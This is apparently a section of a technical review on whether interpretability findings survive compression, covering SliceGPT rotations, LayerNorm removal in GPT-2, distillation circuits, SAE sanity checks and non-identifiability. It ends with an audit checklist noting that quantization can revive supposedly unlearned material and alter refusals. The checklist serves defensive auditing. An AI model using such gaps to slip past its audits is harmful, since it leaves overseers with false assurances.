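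*SliceGPT* uses a different rotation for each block and adds a matrix to convert the residual stream between them, so even within one model the meaning of coordinate 400 changes with depth. It chooses each rotation so that the first coordinates capture most of the variation in the activations, then deletes the last ones. The deletion is not exact, and removing 25% of the coordinates raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 5.47 to 7.24. A direction with little variance can still matter to the model, so deletion might remove a rare or weak feature that the rotation had preserved.

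### Can GPT-2 work without layer normalization?

LayerNorm makes components hard to study one at a time, because each of them affects the size by which the whole stream is divided. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed this dependence from all four sizes of GPT-2. LayerNorm computes

γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of x, and γ and β are learned. Everything here is linear except the division by σ, which differs from token to token. They replaced σ by a constant, its average over a batch of training text.

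Removing all the normalizations at once broke the model beyond repair. Removing them one layer at a time worked, with some fine-tuning steps after each removal so the model could recover. The normalizations before the MLPs went first, then those before the attention heads, and finally the one before the unembedding. An extra loss term encouraged σ, the standard deviation each normalization divides by, to be similar at all tokens. The process took 300 fine-tuning steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest.

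The loss on held-out web text was:

| GPT-2 | Original | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The models without LayerNorm do better than the originals only because they had extra training on text similar to the test data. Their perplexity is 1% to 7% higher than that of models given the same extra training, and longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. Behavior can change far more on unusual text. On the Pile, GPT-2 XL's average loss rose from 2.44 to 130 because of a very small number of sequences where the new model made extremely confident wrong predictions.

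Baroni and colleagues show that GPT-2 can learn to work without LayerNorm. They conclude that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modeling, but the original model may still have used it. Their own work on confidence neurons, described below, suggests that it did.

Removing LayerNorm most clearly benefits direct logit attribution, which estimates how much a component adds directly to a token's logit by holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed. Suppose the residual stream contributes 10 units towards "Mary" and the divisor is 5, so the logit is 2. If one head supplied 4 of the 10 units, its estimated contribution is 4/5 = 0.8. But removing the head might also shrink the divisor to 4. The logit would then be 6/4 = 1.5, so the head's true direct effect would be 2 - 1.5 = 0.5. For the heads of GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average true effect. Without LayerNorm, the error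 is zero by construction. The normalization term in Gupta and colleagues' equation for self-repair would also vanish.

Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching, was about as inaccurate without LayerNorm as with it on 480 Mary-and-John prompts. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for these errors, but other nonlinear parts of the model probably cause them. The method also gave very similar results at each layer of the original and altered models, which suggests that the task still depends on the same layers and positions. But the test patched whole residual-stream vectors, so it can't show whether the same heads perform the task.

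### Which parts of GPT-2 stop working without LayerNorm?

Some neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 regulate how confident the model is. These "confidence neurons" write strongly to the residual stream but shift all logits by about the same amount, which has little direct effect on the softmax output. They lower confidence by making the residual stream larger, so that LayerNorm divides by a larger number and the differences between logits shrink.

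Baroni and colleagues identified the same three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after removing LayerNorm. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages raised the original model's loss but had no effect in the new one. Neuron 3144, for example, still has the outgoing weights of a confidence neuron but no longer regulates confidence, so only a description based on its weights would carry over to the new model. The new model was more confident than the original, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons, so removing LayerNorm doesn't explain all of the change.

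In models with LayerNorm, the residual vector of a text's first token grows to a length of about 3,600, several times that of other tokens, but without LayerNorm it stays between about 300 and 500. Many attention heads direct much of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink, and one explanation is the vector's unusual length. But removing LayerNorm lowered the share of heads that gave this token at least 30% of their attention only from 55% to 45%, so length can't be the whole explanation.

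The fine-tuning was short and started from the original weights, so most coordinates and heads probably kept their meaning. But any finding that involves the size of the stream needs retesting.

### Which components does a distilled student keep?

A distilled "student" learns to reproduce the probabilities that its larger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. Training usually softens these probabilities with a temperature T:

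pᵢ = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

where fᵢ is the logit of token i. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first is 7.4 times as probable at T = 1 but only 2.7 times at T = 2, so the student learns more about the teacher's second choices. Nothing in this objective mentions the teacher's internal workings.

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2 small with DistilGPT2, a student with six layers instead of twelve. The task was to continue a series of numbers scattered through a text, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They searched for the heads and MLPs whose removal lowered the logit difference between the right number and the last one given by at least 20%. They then matched heads by their attention patterns. Heads are numbered from zero, so 4.4 is head 4 in layer 4:

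| Role of the head | Teacher | Student | Loss when removed: teacher | Loss when removed: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects similar items | 1.5 | none found | 28% (1.7 logits) | – |
| Detects the numbers | 4.4 | 2.4 | 33% (2.0) | 88% (3.3) |
| Moves them to the last token | 7.11 | 3.11 | 42% (2.5) | 73% (2.7) |
| Finds the next number | 9.1 | 4.1 | 35% (2.1) | 78% (2.9) |

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student relies more heavily on each component and has fewer backups. The percentages exaggerate this, because the student's logit difference started at only 3.75, compared with 6.1 for the teacher. Removing the second head in the student's chain lowered the logit difference by about as many logits as in the teacher.

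The same pattern appeared in a larger pair, Llama-3.1-8B and a student with half as many layers, although the student did the task slightly better than its teacher. Eight of the student's components each caused a loss of at least 20% when removed, compared with two of the teacher's.

The MLPs also changed. The teacher's MLP in layer 8 slightly favored the last number given over the next one, and the student has no close match for it. The student's MLP in layer 4 resembles the teacher's MLPs in layers 9 and 10, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69, so Haskins and Adams think it merged their functions. The evidence is only suggestive without the similarity between the two teacher MLPs as a baseline.

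Closely matching components can also differ in importance. In another pair, BERT and its student DistilBERT, the last MLPs had a similarity of 0.93, but removing that MLP reduced the logit difference by 77% in BERT and only 5% in DistilBERT.

### Did the student's heads move?

All three heads that the student kept for the number task have the same head number as in the teacher. If the student had learned its heads from scratch, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,728. The likely reason, given in *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026), is that DistilGPT2's layers started as copies of about every other GPT-2 layer. The matches suggest that student layers 2, 3 and 4 came from teacher layers 4, 7 and 9. Training then left the heads in place. If the layers were copied this way, the teacher's layer 8 was never copied, so the absence of its unhelpful MLP may not support Haskins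 and Adams's suggestion that distillation filters out bad behavior.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested two other tasks, with very different results:

| Task | GPT-2 accuracy | DistilGPT2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Mary and John | 94.8% | 35.2% |

On the Greater-Than task, the attention patterns of student head 4.1 and teacher head 9.1, the same pair as in the number task, had an average correlation of 0.945. The paper describes this as "active remapping" of the teacher's head into a shallower layer, but if the student's head started as a copy of the teacher's, no remapping took place. The paper also acknowledges not verifying the whole chain of steps around the head.

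On the Mary-and-John task, the student usually preferred the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, but did not test, that the student favors whichever name it has seen more often. They found no student head that worked as a name mover, whereas Haskins and Adams found a loose match, head 5.2, which attends to the right name only weakly. Both teams agree that the student fails the task, but they disagree about how much of the old mechanism is left.

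Faumi and Sumanathilaka searched for leftovers of the circuit's early heads in the wrong student layers, because they used the teacher's layer numbers. They tested student head 4.11, for example, because head 4.11 in GPT-2 attends to the previous token. Haskins and Adams found that head's counterpart at 2.11, where the copied layers would put it. By the same reasoning, student heads 4.6 and 4.9 are worth checking, because they may have started as copies of two of GPT-2's name movers. But a head that encodes years in GPT-2's layer 1 has a counterpart with a similar effect in the student's layer 1, which doesn't fit this account because that student layer probably came from a different teacher layer.

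The paper's explanation for the contrast is that a circuit survives if its critical steps fit within the student's depth. Two circuits are too few to test this. The Mary-and-John circuit is long, but its main steps could in principle fit into six layers. Perhaps the student didn't learn them because sentences that need them are rare in ordinary text.

Features seem to survive partially. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka applied GPT-2's SAEs to the student at the same layer numbers, reconstruction error in the last layer was 35 times the teacher's. When they matched layers by relative depth instead, feature activations in the middle and late layers typically had a correlation of about 0.53 with those in the teacher. The old SAEs probably work at all because weights copied from the teacher gave the student the same coordinates.

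### Can one score or train for the same mechanism?

Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score that compares all the components of a teacher and student automatically. For each teacher component t, they find the most similar student component s and calculate

A = average of S(t, s) · (1 − |Iₜ − Iₛ|)

S is the similarity of the two components' activations, and I is how much removing a component hurts performance on the task, scaled so that the most important component in each model has a value of 1.

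This score can be high even when the circuit has failed. It is 0.92 for GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 on the Mary-and-John task, which the student, DistilGPT2, gets wrong. Most components in either model hardly affect a given task, so their similarly small effects raise the average. Averaging only over components that matter in at least one of the models would be more informative.

Distillation can also train the student to preserve a mechanism from the teacher. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds an objective that trains selected circuits in the student to resemble the teacher's, as measured by the overall geometry of their activations. The method aims to transfer a capability, and the paper doesn't claim that the two mechanisms become strictly equivalent.

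If a transformer is distilled into a Mamba-like model, claims about its algorithms could still hold for the student, though claims about its attention heads can't. Induction would be a good test. Mamba models trained without a teacher store a pair of neighboring tokens one token late. If a distilled Mamba has the same delay, distillation has probably transferred the behavior without changing how Mamba implements it. Testing this would require a second Mamba trained on the same text without the teacher, and interchange interventions to check which steps each model follows.

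## What would stability prove about an interpretability claim?

A finding that survives compression describes the compressed model as well as it describes the original. Its survival is only modest evidence that the finding is correct, because some artifacts of interpretability methods survive just as easily. A finding that doesn't survive may still describe the original model correctly. How much either result proves depends on what the researcher claimed and how often a false finding would pass the same test.

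### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim "this head copies the right name to the output" could be about the released weights of GPT-2 small, a 4-bit copy of them, or language models in general.

Tests on GPT-2 small can settle the claim about that model, which could be true even if no other model had such a head. The claim about the 4-bit copy requires tests on that copy, and the general claim requires tests on separately trained models. Testing a hundred quantized copies of GPT-2 would not establish the general claim, because they all inherit the same random starting weights and training text. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model by its architecture, initial weights and training data, and points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like.

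Trott lists five ways two models might share a circuit: the components may serve the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same stage of training, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. A quantized copy keeps every head's position and training history, so the main question is whether each head still serves the same function. Separately trained models can differ in all five ways.

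Trott tracked heads that attend to the previous token through the training of Pythia models in four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size. At every size, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their positions were less consistent, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed. Within Pythia, a claim about when these heads form therefore generalizes better than a claim about where they form. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the model uses them, and all the models were trained on the same text.

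### The argument from robustness

Rounding and one-shot pruning involve no training, so they can damage a mechanism but are unlikely to build a new one. If the model can still do the task afterwards, something that was already there must still be working, so a correct account of the mechanism should still hold. But a false finding that came from a chance pattern in one set of activations should not reappear when the analysis is repeated on the changed weights.

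The argument is weaker when compression includes retraining, as distillation does, because training can build a replacement. Even without retraining, self-repair means that a second mechanism may already have been available. The result also has to be read together with what happened to the model's behavior:

| | Behavior intact | Behavior damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Finding survives | Some support for the finding, unless an artifact would survive too | The damage is elsewhere, or the finding misses something the behavior needs |
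| Finding fails | The finding was an artifact, another mechanism took over, or the test itself broke | What a correct account would predict, if the damage matches it |

The lower right cell is easy to overlook. Suppose a circuit is responsible for one task, and 3-bit rounding disrupts both the circuit and the task but leaves similar tasks unharmed. This result supports the original claim even though the circuit did not survive.

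### Why survival can be cheap

Some apparent findings don't depend on anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE. To score a description, they had the language model use it to judge whether highlighted words in a text had activated the feature.

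In Pythia-6.9B, features from the trained and randomized models had similar scores. The scores fell to about chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word had a new random embedding. In the smallest models, features from random weights scored noticeably worse than those from trained ones.

Part of the explanation may be that a random network preserves structure already present in its input. If an activation is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

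Wx = (WD) z

The sparse list z stays the same when the directions change, so an SAE can still recover it. Heap and colleagues found similar behavior in small networks that also had nonlinear layers, but didn't establish whether this happens in the randomized transformers.

The two kinds of model did differ in how many tokens activated a feature. If token i accounts for a share pᵢ of a feature's total activation, the spread is the entropy

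−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero when the feature responds to a single token. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomized ones it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth. A feature for one word would probably also survive most compression, since even a badly damaged model receives different embeddings for different words. Its survival would reveal little about what the model had learned. Heap and colleagues stress that their results don't show that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models, only that good average scores can't prove that they do.

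An SAE can also score well without learning its directions freely. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones.

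Some of these SAEs were less restricted than the word "random" suggests. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It could therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction. The results are better evidence that the scores don't distinguish good dictionaries from poor ones than that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

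Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic setting, where some features were much rarer than others, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth design recovered 43%. If SAEs miss rare features in real models too, a survival rate covers only the features the SAE found, which may not include the ones an auditor cares about.

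They also observed that an SAE's directions stay near their random starting values while its loss levels off early in training. This strengthens the suspicion that the high survival rates Borobia and colleagues found after pruning came partly from the SAEs sharing a seed.

Causal tests can also be easy to pass. An interchange intervention needs a map that locates each variable of the proposed algorithm in the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a map of unrestricted form can align any algorithm perfectly with any network. Its experiments, which include the Mary-and-John task, produced near-perfect alignment even in randomly initialized networks.

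Allowing only linear maps limits this freedom. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks can do so. A linear map is therefore a reasonable default for language models. In a compression study, one can restrict the test further by fitting the map to the original model and applying it unchanged to the compressed copy, so that a finding can't survive just because the researcher fitted a new map.

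### Why loss can be innocent

The claim that GPT-2 Medium's neuron 3144 regulates confidence fails in the version without layer normalization, but it is still true of the original model.

A feature can seem to disappear when only the measuring tool has failed, as when an SAE trained on the original model is applied to a rotated copy. A researcher should therefore try to repair the tool before concluding that the feature is gone. If the repair restores the original readings, the feature was still there.

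### How far should survival change one's mind?

Suppose a researcher has 200 findings, half real and half artifacts. Assume for illustration that 90% of the real findings and 60% of the artifacts survive a certain compression test. Then 90 real findings and 60 artifacts survive, so a surviving finding has a 60% chance of being real. Ten real findings and 40 artifacts fail, so a finding that fails has a 20% chance of being real. Since the chance was 50% before the test, failure changes the researcher's view more than survival does.

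In general,

odds after survival = odds before × (survival rate of real findings / survival rate of artifacts)

Here the ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumed test | Real findings that survive | Artifacts that survive | Chance of being real after survival | Chance of being real after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
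| A nearly harmless change | 99% | 98% | 50% | 33% |
| A drastic change | 50% | 40% | 56% | 45% |
| A change that scrambles artifacts | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

8-bit rounding hardly changes anything, so surviving it is almost no evidence that a finding is real, although it helps anyone who wants to use the finding in the 8-bit model. More tests help only if they can fail for different reasons. Passing three independent tests like the first would raise the chance that the finding is real to 77%. But Duan found that largely the same features failed under rounding and pruning, so surviving both is little more evidence than surviving one.

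The artifact rate could be estimated by randomizing a model's weights, training an SAE on the randomized model, then quantizing that model and counting the features that survive. None of the compression studies described so far included this control. It would be imperfect, because random weights have fewer extreme values than trained ones and so may round more accurately.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for controls of this kind throughout the field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights: a probe on its activations classified film reviews as positive or negative better than chance. Besides full randomization, the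 paper recommends randomizing single blocks of a model, shuffling the labels and using partly trained checkpoints.

### When several explanations fit one model

Even a finding that isn't an artifact may be only one of several explanations that fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this non-identifiability, meaning that the accepted tests don't single out one explanation. They trained tiny networks to compute logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute XOR as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which gives the same output through different intermediate steps.

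One such network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible circuit. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. A search for ways to assign a logical operation to every neuron in a circuit, consistent with its activations, found an average of 536 per circuit. A search in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for matching places in the network, found 159 mappings that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

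Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced that number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts may not carry over to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, aside from added noise, so there are few chances to tell explanations apart. Many of the circuits may also be the same circuit with a few unnecessary neurons added. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toy models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

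Evidence from real language models suggests a milder form of the problem. Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions on their copying task and found no sign that circuits with different connections computed differently. In a smaller test on subject-verb agreement, such circuits were again largely interchangeable. If circuits with different connections compute the same thing, a claim about the algorithm could still be a unique explanation, even though a claim that particular connections do the task is not.

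For a single fixed model, it is reasonable to argue that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the model's behavior. The choice of explanation matters once the model is compressed, because two circuits that both explain the original can lead to different predictions about the copy. If rounding damages the heads in one circuit but not those in the other, a researcher who reported only the first would wrongly expect the copy to fail.

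### Do transformed models narrow the choice?

Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that pass all of them perfectly, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out. If E₀ is the set that passes every test on the original model and E₁ the set that passes on a compressed copy, the explanations that pass on both are

E₀ ∩ E₁

This set can't be larger than E₀, but it is smaller only if compression affects the candidates differently. A rotation of the residual stream affects all circuits of heads and neurons equally, so it rules out none of them. Rounding can rule some out by damaging certain components more than others.

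Requiring an explanation to hold in both the original and the quantized model may rule out the correct one. Suppose the original model has two mechanisms, A and B, each able to do the task alone, and normally relies on A. Rounding damages A, and B takes over. Only B passes the tests on both models, so a researcher would keep the wrong account of the original. Explanations that pass on both models are informative about the original only if the two models use the same mechanism, which is what is in question.

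Pruning might leave fewer candidate explanations because fewer connections remain. That would make the pruned model easier to explain, but it wouldn't show which candidate was right about the original. A better way to choose between two candidates is to disable the components each one identifies in the original model and compare the results. Compression can then separately test whether the chosen explanation also predicts what happens in the compressed model.

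### Circuit stability as a predictor of generalization

A different kind of stability might reveal how well a model handles new inputs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares circuits across versions of a task within one model. For each connection e, Sun defines

c(e) = average loss without e − average loss of the full model

so that more important connections have higher values. The model's circuit is stable if the ranking of its connections stays similar from one version of the task to another.

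Sun tested this on Gemma-2-2B with addition problems of up to eight digits per number. The circuits and the accuracy both varied with whether the longer number came first or second. The model answered 70% of problems correctly when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but only 47% when the six-digit number came second. The order shouldn't affect a model that has a general method for addition. On a task about sports facts, prompting two larger models to reason step by step made their circuits more stable and their answers more accurate.

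Stability isn't always desirable. In logical expressions that contain only "not", parentheses make no difference, so a model should treat expressions with and without them alike. Microsoft's phi-1.5 used different circuits for the two and did much worse with parentheses. When the expressions also contained "and", parentheses could change the answer, and Sun counts a change of circuit as correct behavior. Judging whether a circuit change is good or bad therefore requires knowing how the task should work.

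These results are suggestive, but "predict" is too strong a word for them. Sun compared circuits with accuracy on a few tasks and didn't forecast performance on untested ones. The measure is also noisy in principle, because a rank correlation counts the order of all the connections in Gemma's graph. There are more than 79,000, and most of them probably hardly matter to addition.

Sun did not study compression, so it is unknown whether a circuit that is stable across versions of a task is also more likely to survive quantization. The measure could still be useful for comparing models with different architectures, because it compares each model only with itself and so doesn't require the models to have matching components. If quantization made a model's circuits for long and short additions less alike, that might be an early sign that the model would generalize worse, even if its accuracy on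 familiar problems had hardly changed.

### What would an audit of a quantized model have to recheck?

Where possible, an audit should examine the model that people will use, with the same weight file, software and rounding of activations. If auditors can examine only the original model, they should limit their conclusions to it.

An earlier audit of the original is still useful as a list of claims to test again:

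| Claim about the original | What to recheck on the quantized copy |
|---|---|
| It refuses harmful requests | The same requests, counting every changed answer as well as the average |
| It has forgotten certain material | Attempts to recover the material, since 4-bit rounding can bring it back |
| A probe or SAE feature detects a concept | Misses and false alarms at the old threshold, on identical text and then on text the copy writes |
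| Steering along a direction changes a behavior | The same edit at the same strength, with random directions for comparison |
| A circuit carries out a task | Strict ablations and each component's direct contribution, because self-repair can hide damage |
| A search found no sign of a dangerous behavior | The whole search |

The last row is the most demanding because researchers can check a known feature directly, but a failed search gives them no direction or head to recheck.

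For rare and dangerous behavior, auditors need examples of the behavior itself, because ordinary text may contain none, and they need many of them. If an old probe detects all of 300 independent test cases on the copy, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. With only 30 cases, all detected, it could be nearly 10%.

The controls can take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that with 20 randomized comparisons, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the customary 0.05. Twenty random steering directions would therefore be enough for a first check of whether an edit's effect is specific to its direction. Training SAEs on randomized copies of a large model takes much more compute, so auditors may have to reserve it for claims that rest on SAE features alone.

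Trott considers the objection that automated tools could make transfer less important, because researchers could analyze each new model from scratch. Such fresh analysis would be the best outcome for an audit. Until such tools are reliable and affordable, auditors need to record which quantizer, bit-width and software their results cover, so that a change to any of them prompts a new check.
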